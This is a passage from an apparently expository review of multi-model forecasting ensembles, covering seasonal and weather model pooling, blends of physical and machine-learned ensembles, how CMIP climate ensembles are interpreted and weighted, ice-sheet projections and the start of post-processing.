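To separate the two effects, ECMWF ran its own seasonal model with 54 members for the May start dates from 1987 to 1999. Hagedorn and colleagues compared this ensemble with 54 members drawn at random from the seven-model pool, again for tropical summer temperature. They rescaled the reliability and resolution terms of the Brier score so that higher is better, and the skill score is the sum of the two rescaled terms minus 1.

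| Ensemble | Brier skill score | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF model, 54 members | 0.170 | 0.959 | 0.211 |
| Seven models, 54 members | 0.222 | 0.994 | 0.227 |

The pool still performed clearly better when the ensembles were the same size, and about two-thirds of its advantage came from better reliability. Palmer and colleagues repeated the comparison for tropical summer rainfall with ensembles of 9 to 54 members. Both kinds improved with more members, but the gap between them stayed about the same.

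Hagedorn and colleagues tried every combination of models for tropical rainfall. Pooling two of the poorer models gave a worse result than a single-model ensemble of the same size. Every combination of three models beat the single-model ensemble, and the gain levelled off at about six models.

This is good evidence that different formulations help, although the large single-model ensemble came from only one model, with one start date a year over 13 years. It also varied only the starting state, so the test does not show whether perturbing the model's physics would have closed the gap. Yan and Tang (2012) cite a comparison by Doblas-Reyes and colleagues, who found that a multi-model ensemble was better than either altering a model's constants or adding randomness to its physics for lead times shorter than five months. They described the three methods as complementary.

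### Overconfidence and new information

Because so much of the gain came from reliability, pooling might only correct the overconfidence of the single models. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller tested this in *Can multi-model combination really enhance the prediction skill of probabilistic ensemble forecasts?* (2008), using artificial forecasts so that they could set each model's skill and overconfidence. A pool beat its best model only when the models were overconfident. Even a clearly poor model could then help, because pooling both widened the spread and reduced the error of the mean. Widening the spread of a single ensemble did not seem to give the same improvement. Temperature forecasts from DEMETER supported these conclusions.

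The identity for the CRPS shows that averaging models can help even when they are not overconfident. Suppose rain depends on two independent signals, each present on half of all days. The chance of rain is 90% with both signals, 50% with one and 10% with neither. Each of two models detects a different signal and forecasts 70% when it is present and 30% when it is not. Both models are perfectly reliable, and each has a Brier score of 0.21. Their average forecast is 70% with both signals, 50% with one and 30% with neither. It scores better, at 0.19, because it uses both signals. A forecaster who knew both signals and the correct probabilities would score 0.17. The average does worse than that because it is underconfident. For example, rain falls on 90% of the days when the average forecast is 70%.

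Pooling can therefore add information as well as reduce overconfidence. Forecasters who already have one very good ensemble need to know how much of this benefit they could get by statistically correcting that ensemble instead.

### Pooling the weather centres' ensembles

Researchers can study this question for weather forecasts with TIGGE, an archive of operational ensemble forecasts from 13 global centres. It was originally called the THORPEX Interactive Grand Global Ensemble, after THORPEX, an international research programme on forecasts up to two weeks ahead. Lock, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) report in *TIGGE at 20* that the centres began sending data in October 2006 and that the current phase runs until 2028.

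In *Comparing TIGGE multimodel forecasts with reforecast-calibrated ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2012), Hagedorn, Buizza and colleagues used the TIGGE archive to study forecasts of temperature outside the tropics, at 850 hPa and at two metres above the ground. Pooling the ensembles of nine centres did not improve on ECMWF's ensemble alone, but pooling only the four best, from Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and ECMWF, did. The multi-model ensemble could not improve on ECMWF's ensemble without including it.

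They then corrected ECMWF's ensemble for its average errors and its lack of spread, using forecasts for past dates that ECMWF had run with its current model. The corrected ensemble was at least as good as the multi-model ensemble. For temperature a week or two ahead, one excellent model with a long record of past forecasts could therefore replace several models. This correction is harder for seasonal forecasters because each year gives them only one case per season. The 22 years of DEMETER forecasts provide 22 cases for estimating the errors of a summer forecast.

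Another difference between the two studies is that no model in DEMETER was consistently the best, and pooling helps most in that situation. In TIGGE, one ensemble was better than the others for these variables, so the weaker ensembles were worth including only if they were very different from it.

### The median of several air-quality models

Air-quality forecasters use a multi-model ensemble for a different purpose, to produce a single forecast. The Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service, which ECMWF runs for the European Union, forecasts ozone, fine particles and other pollutants over Europe with eleven separately built models. Its main forecast is the median of the models at each grid point.

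The median protects users from a model that is badly wrong. If five models forecast ozone levels of 80, 85, 90, 95 and 180 µg/m³, the mean is 106 but the median is 90, and it would still be 90 if the highest value were 500. But the median can erase a feature when the models disagree about where it is. If each of eleven models forecasts a narrow plume of smoke, but no more than five of the plumes overlap anywhere, the median map shows no plume.

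The models also share important inputs, including ECMWF's weather forecast and the estimates of emissions. Their spread therefore reflects differences in chemistry, transport and numerical methods more than uncertainty about the wind. If the forecast wind direction is wrong, all eleven models may place the pollution over the wrong town. The ensemble helps produce a robust single forecast, but the share of models that predict pollution above a limit would not be a reliable estimate of the probability of exceeding it.

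### Physical and learned ensembles in one blend

Machine-learned ensembles give forecasters a new kind of model to add to a pool. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues, writing in October 2026, tested whether a learned ensemble adds anything to a blend and whether the fact that it is learned matters. They used three ensembles:

- MOGREPS-UK, the Met Office's regional physical ensemble, with a 2.2 km grid and 18 members from six successive hourly starts
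- ECMWF's global physical ensemble, with 50 members
- AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's learned ensemble, with 50 members

One study forecast midnight temperatures at more than 100 sites in the United Kingdom from November 2024 to January 2025, one to five days ahead. For each ensemble, it used the share of members above a given temperature as the probability of exceeding that temperature, at 41 thresholds from −10 to 30 °C. It then combined the ensembles in pairs by averaging their probabilities, with a weight of 80% on the better ensemble and 20% on the other.

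MOGREPS-UK was the best single ensemble for the first four days, but both ECMWF ensembles overtook it on day five. The blend of MOGREPS-UK and AIFS-CRPS performed better than either alone at every lead time. It had better resolution than either ensemble at all three temperature thresholds examined and was about as reliable as the more reliable of the two, so blending did more than correct overconfidence.

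The blend of MOGREPS-UK with ECMWF's physical ensemble was about as good, so the improvement did not depend on including a learned model. The blend of ECMWF's physical and learned ensembles was worse at almost all lead times. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues explain this partly through the difference term of the CRPS, which they calculated for forecasts two days ahead.

| Blend | Difference term as a share of the blend's CRPS |
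|---|---|
| MOGREPS-UK and AIFS-CRPS | about 12% |
| MOGREPS-UK and ECMWF physical | about 11% |
| ECMWF physical and AIFS-CRPS | about 9% |

The two ECMWF ensembles are the most similar pair, although one solves physical equations and the other, AIFS-CRPS, is a neural network. This is probably because AIFS-CRPS was trained on ERA5, which ECMWF produced with an earlier version of its physical model, whereas the Met Office developed its model separately.

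The 12% compares the blend with the weighted mean of its members' scores, not with its best member. If AIFS-CRPS scored 20% worse than MOGREPS-UK, that mean would be 1.04 times MOGREPS-UK's score. Dividing by 1.12 gives 0.93, so the blend would be 7% better than MOGREPS-UK alone.

The gap between 9% and 12% is also small, and ensemble size may explain part of it. Two finite samples from the same distribution differ by chance, which adds

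wᵢwⱼ(1/Mᵢ + 1/Mⱼ)

to the difference term, as a fraction of the CRPS of an infinitely large ensemble. Here Mᵢ and Mⱼ are the numbers of members. With weights of 80% and 20%, this comes to 0.6% for two ensembles of 50 members and 1.2% for ensembles of 18 and 50. The small size of MOGREPS-UK could therefore account for about half a percentage point of its apparent difference from the ECMWF ensembles. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues acknowledge that the components' own scores had much more influence on the results than the difference term. The blend of the two ECMWF ensembles did worse mainly because it lacked MOGREPS-UK, the most skilful ensemble at most lead times.

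A blend of all three ensembles, weighted 50% MOGREPS-UK, 30% ECMWF's physical ensemble and 20% AIFS-CRPS, did best overall, especially from day two, and its spread best matched its error. For longer lead times, the Met Office's global ensemble replaced MOGREPS-UK in the blend, although it was less skilful over the United Kingdom than either ECMWF ensemble. The three-model blend still beat the best single ensemble up to about eight days ahead, where the Met Office forecasts ended. From there to day 15, a blend of the two ECMWF ensembles beat either one alone.

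The test covers one country and mostly one winter, although wind speeds and a check on temperatures in July 2025 gave similar results. The researchers also used scores from the evaluation months to choose which ensemble received 80% of the weight, whereas a forecaster would have had to choose in advance. This probably favours the blends only slightly, because each pair and lead time involved just one choice, but it matters most around day five, where the ranking changed.

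### NOAA's combined ensemble

NOAA already runs such a combination, the Hybrid Global Ensemble Forecast System (HGEFS), which pools the 31 members of its physical ensemble, GEFS, with the 31 members of its learned ensemble, AIGEFS. It issues forecasts four times a day, up to ten days ahead, according to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*. Both ensembles start from the same perturbed states. The learned members also differ in their network weights, which the developers saved at different stages of training.

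Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, report that the combined ensemble consistently outperforms both of the ensembles it combines for all major variables, including two-metre temperature and ten-metre wind. It has a better CRPS, a smaller error in the ensemble mean and a closer match between spread and error.

This comparison is between ensembles of 62 and 31 members. If all the members were equally good draws from one distribution, doubling their number would improve the CRPS by 1.6%, so only a larger gain is evidence that combining two kinds of model helps. The improved match between spread and error is more informative, because adding members of the same kind would not change that match after the usual correction for ensemble size.

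*Understanding Similarities and Differences* (2025) compares the two halves, GEFS and a test version of the learned ensemble, in two forecasts over the United States, one from February and one from July 2024. Their errors rose and fell together over the 16 days, and their maps of spread had a correlation of about 0.8. In some cases their average errors had opposite signs, which is when pooling helps most, but two forecasts are too few to show how often this happens.

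HGEFS improved forecasts of hurricane tracks, but its intensity forecasts were worse than those of GEFS alone. ECMWF's physical and learned ensembles both underestimate the strongest winds in tropical cyclones, the learned one by much more. If NOAA's two ensembles have the same fault, pooling them won't cancel their errors, just as averaging forecasts of 22 and 24 °C won't when the outcome is 20 °C. A forecaster can avoid the problem by using the combined ensemble for the track and the physical one for the intensity.

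### Errors that the models share

Pooling reduces the errors that differ between models but leaves those they share. Suppose N models have errors with the same variance v, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r. The average of their forecasts then has an expected squared error of

v[r + (1 − r)/N].

With r = 0.6, three models reduce the squared error by 27% and six by 33%, but adding more can never bring the reduction above 40%. This is one possible reason the gain in DEMETER levelled off at about six models.

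Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *TaiJi*, found a shared error of this kind in tropical cyclone forecasts. They combined three learned models with ECMWF's single forecast and its ensemble mean. All the models moved the cyclones too slowly along their tracks, and an equally weighted average keeps such a bias. They trained a neural network to combine the tracks, and it halved the bias for lead times up to 60 hours. At 36 hours, its track error was about 10% smaller than that of the equally weighted average.

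They also trained a network to combine global weather maps. It sets the weights at each grid point from the state of the atmosphere at the start of the forecast, then adds a correction. In tests on 2020, it beat every component for nearly all combinations of eight variables and lead times up to ten days. Among the components, the learned models GraphCast and Pangu-Weather did best at short lead times, FuXi, another learned model, did best at intermediate ones, and ECMWF's ensemble mean did best at the longest. The test does not show how much of the improvement came from combining the models and how much from the correction. Training either network requires many past forecasts with known outcomes.

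## What a set of climate models represents

Forecasters who pool weather or seasonal models can check the result against many past cases. Climate scientists cannot do this for the warming of the late 21st century, because the outcome is decades away and no past period on record had the same mix of greenhouse gases. Their estimates of this warming are projections, which are forecasts that assume a particular course of future emissions. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues accept in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (2009) that, strictly, nobody can calibrate such projections.

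A count of ensemble members is less informative when there are no past cases to check it against. If 24 of 30 climate models project drier summers in a region, the 80% describes only the models. Converting it into a probability of drier summers requires an assumption about how the models relate to the real climate.

Scientists can compare the models with observations of today's climate, but modellers have already used many of those observations to build and adjust the models. Knutti and colleagues warn that using these data again to test or weight the models may count the same information twice. They also found almost no correlation between models' errors in present-day temperature and the warming they project.

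### Who contributes the models

Most published projections come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres run the same experiments and share the results. The third phase, CMIP3, supplied 23 models from 16 institutions in 11 countries for the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The sixth phase supplied models for the 2021 report, and a seventh is under way.

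A modelling centre contributes to this set if it has the interest and the money, and it usually submits the version of its model that it considers best. Researchers call the result an ensemble of opportunity because nobody designed it as a sample. It is a collection of best estimates and may leave out versions that are less likely but still plausible. In climateprediction.net, by contrast, the designers at least chose which constants to vary and by how much.

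Which models take part can directly affect an ensemble's results. In CMIP3, the range of projected warming in 2100 was narrower for a high-emission scenario than for two lower ones, although uncertainty should grow with warming. This happened because fewer models had run the high scenario. When Knutti and colleagues kept only the models that had run all three scenarios, the ranges for the lower two shrank considerably.

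### Two readings of the same models

Climate scientists have interpreted these ensembles in two ways, which Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, write as equations. Let T be the true value of some quantity and mᵢ the value in model i. In the truth-centred reading, each model is the truth plus an independent error:

mᵢ = T + eᵢ.

In the indistinguishable reading, the models and the truth are all draws from one distribution with mean μ:

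mᵢ = μ + eᵢ and T = μ + e₀.

The second reading is the fair-sample condition from the third section, which treats the truth and the models as exchangeable draws from the same distribution. Under this condition, a scientist can interpret the share of models that predict an outcome as the probability of that outcome.

If every e has variance σ², the expected squared error of the mean of N models is σ²/N under the truth-centred reading, which approaches zero as N grows, but σ²(1 + 1/N) under the indistinguishable reading, which never falls below σ². Under the indistinguishable reading, a single model's error is eᵢ − e₀, with variance 2σ². Any two models share the term e₀, so their errors have a correlation of σ²/(2σ²) = 0.5.

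Knutti and colleagues studied the errors in the CMIP3 models' simulations of present-day surface temperature. The error patterns of most pairs of models were positively correlated. Averaging more models reduced the error considerably up to about five models and hardly at all after ten. The error levelled off at more than half that of a typical single model. A correlation of about 0.3 between the models' errors reproduces these results.

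| | Truth-centred | Indistinguishable | Correlation of 0.3, as in CMIP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two models' errors | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Error of the mean of 22 models, relative to one model | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Limit with unlimited models | 0 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

CMIP3 is closer to the indistinguishable interpretation, but the truth is somewhat nearer the centre of the ensemble than a typical model is. If the models vary around the centre μ with variance σ² and the truth varies around it with variance τ², the correlation between two models' errors is τ²/(τ² + σ²). A correlation of 0.3 then gives a τ of about 0.65σ, so the ensemble is somewhat too wide for this quantity.

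The uncertainty in estimates of climate sensitivity depends heavily on how the set of models is interpreted. Nineteen CMIP3 models had an average sensitivity of 3.2 °C, and the standard deviation in CMIP3 was about 0.69 °C. If each model's sensitivity is the true value plus an independent error, the 95% interval for the true value is 3.2 ± 2.1 × 0.69/√19, or 3.2 ± 0.3 °C. If the true value is instead one more draw from the same bell curve as the models' sensitivities, the interval is 3.2 ± 2.1 × 0.69 × √(1 + 1/19), or 3.2 ± 1.5 °C.

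Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, use the narrower interval to argue against the truth-centred reading. If that reading were right, scientists could predict the future climate as precisely as they liked by building more models and averaging them, without new observations or better theory.

### The test of 2010

In 2010, Annan and Hargreaves directly tested whether the real climate is statistically indistinguishable from the models in the ensemble. Because there is only one present-day climate to check against, they compared models and observations across places instead of dates. They built rank histograms by ranking the observation at each point on the map among the models' values for surface temperature, precipitation and sea-level pressure. Annan's blog post *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010) describes the histograms as not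 quite uniform but "pretty good". They were slightly humped, so the ensemble was a little too wide. Many climate scientists had worried that it was too narrow, and Annan traces this worry to the mistaken expectation that the models should be centred on the truth.

The indistinguishable reading also has a plausible explanation. Modellers cannot scatter their models evenly around the truth because they do not know it. Their choices reflect uncertain beliefs about how the climate works. If the uncertainty in those beliefs is about as large as their error, the truth will be about as far from the centre of the ensemble as a typical model is.

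A flat histogram is weaker evidence for climate models than for weather forecasts, because neighbouring places have similar errors. Annan and Hargreaves estimate that the CMIP3 models differ in only about 5 independent ways for temperature, 8 for precipitation and 3 for pressure. If they differed in 40, as some weather ensembles do, the same departures from flatness would be much stronger evidence against them.

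The test is also weak because modellers adjust their models to match present-day observations. Annan and Hargreaves therefore point to the Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, when the climate was far colder. Modellers had not tuned their models to that period, yet the ensemble agreed fairly well with temperatures reconstructed from ocean sediments. But ice sheets and low carbon dioxide caused that climate, and a model can respond differently to cooling than to warming.

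Christiansen (2020), in *Understanding the distribution of multi-model ensembles*, repeated the comparison of the two readings with the newer CMIP5 models, using a statistical model that includes both as limits. The indistinguishable reading fitted increasingly well at smaller scales in space and time. The journal version, *Understanding the Distribution of Multimodel Ensembles*, reports that large-scale means are an exception. Christiansen's explanation is that modellers tune their models towards observed values of quantities such as global averages, but do not tune the details. Global warming, the most quoted projection, is a large-scale mean, but tuning can centre the models only on observed global temperatures, not on future ones.

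### Right for the wrong reason

Projections are about change, so a test of past trends is more relevant than a test of the average climate. van Oldenborgh, Doblas Reyes and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of regional climate model trends*, compared 91 runs of 37 CMIP5 models with observed trends since 1950. For local temperature trends, the rank histogram was flat within the range expected by chance. *decadal prediction stuff part 1* (2013), a post on Annan's blog, also describes the histogram as flat enough to call the ensemble reliable, with a moderate tendency for the models to warm too much.

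Van Oldenborgh and colleagues then divided each model's local warming by its own global warming to isolate the regional pattern. The observed pattern fell outside the models' range in many more places than chance would explain. The Indian Ocean and western Europe, for example, had warmed faster than the models simulated.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the world has warmed by 0.8 °C and one region by 1.2 °C, or 1.5 times as much. Three models have global warming of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 °C, and in all three the region warms 1.1 times as much as the globe. Their regional warming is 0.66, 0.99 and 1.32 °C. The observed 1.2 °C is inside that range only because the models differ in global warming. Every model has the wrong pattern, with too little warming in the region relative to the globe.

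In the Netherlands, 84% of the models had a smaller temperature trend than observed, and 94% did after correcting for global warming. The models' spread of precipitation trends was too narrow by either measure. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues conclude that the CMIP5 ensemble is not a reliable probability forecast of local climate for the next few decades. An ensemble's spread can therefore be about right for a region's average climate but too small for how that climate changes.

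### Families of models

Modelling centres copy from one another and build on their own earlier work. In *Climate model genealogy* (2011), Masson and Knutti built a tree of models based on the similarity of their simulated temperature or precipitation. Models were grouped together when they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman extended the tree to the next generation in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (2013). The new models agreed better with observations, but most were still closely tied to their predecessors, and some had ideas and code in common with models from other centres.

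Kuma and colleagues traced the code itself in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (2023). According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, they covered 167 models and concentrated on atmospheric physics, especially clouds, which contribute most to the uncertainty in climate sensitivity. The models belong to 12 main families. One of the largest, the CCM family, grew from 3 entries in CMIP3 to 17 in CMIP5 and 32 in CMIP6, according to *Supplement for 'Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks'* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022). An equally weighted average therefore counts such a family more times in each phase.

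Similar output does not prove that two models are related, since both may be accurate. Annan and Hargreaves (2017) therefore use the statistical definition of independence, under which two models are independent, given what a researcher already knows about the ensemble, if learning the output of one does not help the researcher predict the other's output.

Annan and Hargreaves tested whether models from the same centre are independent, using nine pairs of CMIP3 models, each from a single centre. For each pair, they took one model and tried to identify its partner among 24 unlabelled sets of output. They gave the set closest to the known model's output a probability proportional to 1, the next closest 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. The correct partner received a probability of about 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for a random guess, so models from the same centre are not independent. Two models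 from different centres, one French and one American, also had unusually similar temperatures without any obvious link. Annan and Hargreaves would not penalise that pair, because the agreement may come from the climate rather than from copying.

### How many models are there really?

One way to express dependence is an effective number of models, the number of independent ones whose mean would be equally accurate. If N models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation r, the effective number is

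N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

For 30 models with r = 0.3, this gives 30 / 9.7 = 3.1, so they carry about as much information about the mean as three independent models. Five such models are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise this number above 1/0.3 = 3.3.

Annan and Hargreaves cite an estimate that CMIP3 contained about eight effectively independent models, a figure that is easy to misuse. If those eight were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all of them fell on the same side of the true climate sensitivity would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. The models' range of 2.1 to 4.4 °C would then contain the true value with 99% confidence, which Annan and Hargreaves find unrealistic for models with shared limitations.

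The effective number also does not measure shared code. In a fair sample, the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 because all the models are compared with the same truth. Thirty models that shared no code would then have an effective number of only 1.9. Their separate code would not make their mean more accurate, but their range would still contain the truth 29 times in 31. A low effective number is therefore a reason not to trust the mean too much, but it is little evidence of whether the spread is right.

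The mean also understates changes in precipitation, because the models place wetter and drier regions differently and averaging cancels part of the change. Knutti and colleagues found that typical precipitation changes were about 30% smaller in the average map than in the individual models. A planner who used only the average map would prepare for too little change.

### From agreement to truth

Scientists often have more confidence in a result that all the models share. Philosophers call such a result robust, and the argument from robustness to truth has three steps:

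1. The models agree on a hypothesis, for example that a region will become drier.
2. If these models agree on a hypothesis of this kind, it is probably true.
3. Therefore the hypothesis is probably true.

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker found that scientists could not establish the second premise of this argument for present-day climate models. They could defend it if the set were built so that it very likely contained at least one adequate model, but nobody built it that way. A long record of the models agreeing and being right would also support the premise, but no such record exists for changes decades ahead.

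A weaker claim is that agreement among models should raise confidence in a hypothesis. This holds only if agreement is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and errors the models share can undermine that condition. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% prior probability, each model independently gives the right answer 80% of the time, and there is a 10% chance of a shared fault that makes every model support the hypothesis whether or not it is true.

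| Models that all support the hypothesis | Probability if no common fault is possible | Probability with a 10% chance of a common fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 66% |
| 30 | above 99.9% | 50% |

Beyond a few models, further agreement lowers the probability in the last column. Thirty independent models that are each wrong a fifth of the time would almost never be unanimous, so unanimity is evidence that they share a fault. Real models may be right more often than this, but the example shows that counting how many models agree is useless without some idea of how they could all be wrong together.

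Parker also considers whether agreement among models makes a conclusion more secure, meaning that the conclusion would still have support if one model's assumptions turned out to be false. Agreement does this only if the other models don't rely on the same assumptions. If all the models calculate clouds in a similar way, their agreement doesn't protect the conclusion against an error in that calculation.

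Defenders of robustness answer that agreement among models is only part of the evidence. All the models that reproduce the warming of the 20th century include the effect of greenhouse gases, but they treat clouds, oceans and numerics differently. If observations and physics also independently support these varied assumptions, the models' repeated success is evidence for the cause they share. This is a good argument for the influence of greenhouse gases, but it gives much less support to a projection of rainfall in one region, where the models share no well-tested mechanism.

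Dethier instead blames the use of agreement, not the models. Asking only whether all the models fall on the same side of a threshold discards most of their output. By that test, 30 models that project warming of 2.1 to 2.3 °C agree on "more than 2 °C", but 29 that project 3 to 4 °C and one that projects 1.9 °C do not, even though most of them exceed 2 °C by a far larger margin. A statistical analysis that uses the margins still needs one of the two readings, or something similar, to connect the models with the real climate.

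In *Can we trust climate models?*, Hargreaves and Annan accept the broad projections that the globe will warm by around 2 to 4 °C over the century, depending on emissions, and that land will warm about 50% more than the oceans, and high latitudes more than the tropics. They find little evidence so far that predictions at fine scales are trustworthy.

### Can a slightly wrong model give useful probabilities?

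Some philosophers and statisticians doubt that even an excellent model can supply probabilities if its equations are not exactly right. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), Frigg, Bradley and colleagues compare two forecasters. One has a perfect model but an uncertain starting state, and can deal with chaos by running the model from many starting states and reporting probabilities. The other has a nonlinear model with a slight structural error. Frigg and colleagues argue that an ensemble does not give this second forecaster reliable probabilities, because every run follows the wrong equations.

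In a one-variable example of the mechanism, the model computes each new value from the current value x as 4x(1 − x), while the real system follows 4x(1 − x)(1 − 0.01x). If both start from the same value, their results after one step never differ by more than 0.006.

| Step | Model | Real system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

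If an ensemble's starting values have a standard deviation of 0.0001, its spread at step 8 is only about 0.03. It is centred on 0.40 and assigns practically no probability to the real outcome, and adding members would not help.

This danger is sometimes called the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect of small errors in the starting state. William Goodwin and the philosopher Eric Winsberg replied in 2016 that a general argument about nonlinear models does not show that a particular climate model fails for a particular purpose. A system lacks structural stability if some arbitrarily small change to its equations alters its behaviour qualitatively. In later papers, Winsberg and other co-authors argued that this does not imply that most small changes do so, or that they do so soon enough to spoil a forecast. They also objected that one chosen example cannot establish a general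 effect comparable to chaos.

In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) argue that these criticisms fail. They make the conditional claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error in principle limits the probability forecasts it can give.

Weather forecasts support a middle position. Their models are certainly wrong in structure, but forecasters measured how much too narrow the resulting spread was and widened it enough to make many of their probabilities reliable. Nobody can make that measurement for 2100. Climate projections do have one advantage, which is that they predict averages over decades, not the state on a given day. The two rules in the example could disagree completely at step 8 and still have similar long-run averages. Whether a real model's structural errors distort its long-run response to carbon dioxide depends on that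 model's physics, and neither side's general argument is enough to settle it.

### Weighting the models

If some models are near copies and others perform badly, an obvious repair is to give them less weight. A widely used formula gives model i a weight proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)),

where Dᵢ is the model's distance from observations, Sᵢⱼ is its distance from each other model j, and the two σ values determine how strictly the formula treats errors and similarity.

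Suppose two identical models project 3 °C of warming and a third, very different from them, projects 5 °C. The plain average is 3.7 °C. If all three match observations equally well, each identical model gets half the weight of the third, and the average rises to 4.0 °C. If the identical models are instead 0.5σ_D from observations and the third is σ_D away, the average falls to 3.6 °C.

Annan and Hargreaves derive a simpler correction for related pairs. In their tests, moving 40% of the way from the ensemble mean towards a model's relative reduced the error in predicting that model by about 10%. This corresponds to a weight of 1/1.4, or about 0.7, for each of the two. They calculate that such corrections matter little in an ensemble like CMIP3. If 8 of 15 independent models gain a near copy, the ensemble is still equivalent to 14.6 equally weighted models. But if 21 of 30 entries were copies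 of one model, the same calculation would give only 2.0. Such corrections are becoming more relevant in practice as the large model families grow. Kuma and colleagues found that weighting by family or by shared code removed part of the difference in climate sensitivity between CMIP5 and CMIP6.

Weighting by performance is harder to justify, because it requires a model's skill today to be related to its projection. Knutti and colleagues found that in most places the correlation between a model's present temperature and its future warming was below 0.4. Even if a correlation of 0.4 were real, using it would narrow the spread by only 8%, since √(1 − 0.4²) = 0.92. Keeping only the half of the models with the best overall scores barely narrowed the spread of rainfall projections. Very small selections looked more consistent, but mostly because the standard deviation of a few values tends to be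 too low.

Past warming is a more promising criterion for weighting models, because a model that responds too strongly to greenhouse gases will usually also overestimate past warming. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues) reviews weighting schemes and ways to test them on data not used to set the weights. For example, researchers can treat one model as the truth, weight the others by how well they match its simulated past, and compare their weighted projection with its simulated future. This test cannot detect an error that all the models share.

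The question became urgent with CMIP6, whose models have climate sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. Several of the most sensitive warmed faster than the real world in recent decades. For its sixth assessment (2021), the IPCC estimated sensitivity from physical processes, observed warming and past climates rather than by counting models. Its best estimate was 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. It then constrained its projections of global temperature using observed warming and simple models adjusted to match this estimate. The projected warming for the highest emission scenario is 3.3 to 5.7 °C above the late 19th century by 2081–2100.

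When climate scientists weighted the CMIP6 models by performance and independence in 2020, the average projected warming in that scenario between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 also fell, from 4.1 to 3.7 °C.

For many regional maps, the IPCC compared the models at a fixed level of global warming, such as 2 °C, whenever each model reached it. This keeps models that warm too fast from distorting the maps, but it also removes the differences in global warming between models. When van Oldenborgh and colleagues removed those differences from CMIP5, the remaining spread was too small, so the models' range on such maps may not cover the full uncertainty.

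### Ice sheets

Ensembles of ice-sheet models have the same problems, but worse. In ISMIP6, the ice-sheet project linked to CMIP6, 13 groups calculated how Antarctica would respond to high emissions. Their estimates of its contribution to sea level by 2100, relative to a run with a constant climate, ranged from a fall of about 8 cm to a rise of 30 cm. The results differ even in sign because warmer air brings more snow to the interior, while warmer water melts the floating ice at the edges and lets the glaciers behind it flow faster.

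The share of runs that show a rise in sea level is not the probability of a rise. The modelling groups took their climate data from a few global models, and many used the same formula for melting under the floating ice, so there are fewer independent estimates than runs. Past observations are also a weak check on the models, because satellites have measured the ice sheets for only a few decades and the ice can take centuries or longer to respond.

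A process missing from every model is a greater concern. For example, tall ice cliffs might collapse under their own weight once the floating ice in front of them has gone. Scientists disagree about how fast this could happen, and the ISMIP6 runs did not include it, so reweighting those runs cannot reveal its effect. The IPCC's sixth assessment therefore excluded such processes from its likely range for sea level and used other modelling and expert judgement to describe them. It concluded that a total rise approaching 2 m by 2100 under very high emissions could not be ruled out, but gave no probability for it.

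Thompson and Smith, in *Escape from model land*, recommend this separation more generally, arguing that decisions are more robust when they rest on the best estimate of a real-world quantity than on the best value inside an imperfect model. Weather forecasters can get from the model value to the real-world estimate by checking thousands of past forecasts against what happened, but forecasters of an ice sheet in 2100 need experts to state how likely it is that all the models are wrong.

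## Calibrating the output of one ensemble

Weather forecasters can compare thousands of past ensembles with what happened and use the differences to correct the next one. This statistical correction, known as post-processing, usually turns the members into a probability distribution for one quantity at one place and time.

The fraction of raw ensemble members that predict an event is rarely a good final probability for it. The members are often biased on average and spread too little, particularly in forecasts for a single location near the ground. *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, 2005) adds that most ensembles include only some of the sources of uncertainty. Their spread can therefore be too small on nearly all days, even if it is larger on days with larger errors.

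### Dressing the members

One remedy is to put a distribution of possible errors around each member and average the results, which forecasters call dressing. With M members xᵢ and an error density g, the forecast density is

p(y) = (1/M) Σᵢ g(y − xᵢ).

Suppose three members forecast 11, 12 and 13 °C. None is below 10 °C, so counting the members gives a 0% chance of a temperature below 10 °C. If each member has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, the chances are 25%, 9% and 2%, which average 12%.

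The variance of a dressed forecast is the variance of the members plus the variance of the errors added to them, so the forecast will be too wide if those errors are too wide. Using the past errors of all members would count the spread twice. In a large fair ensemble with variance σ², a single member's error has variance 2σ². Adding the variance of the members gives 3σ², three times the correct value.

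Roulston and Smith therefore proposed in 2003 to use only the error of the best member in each past ensemble. For a single temperature, one of 50 members will usually be close by luck, so they compared many variables at once to find the best member. Raftery and colleagues objected that which member was best is usually in considerable doubt, and that the best member may differ from one variable to another.

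### Bayesian model averaging

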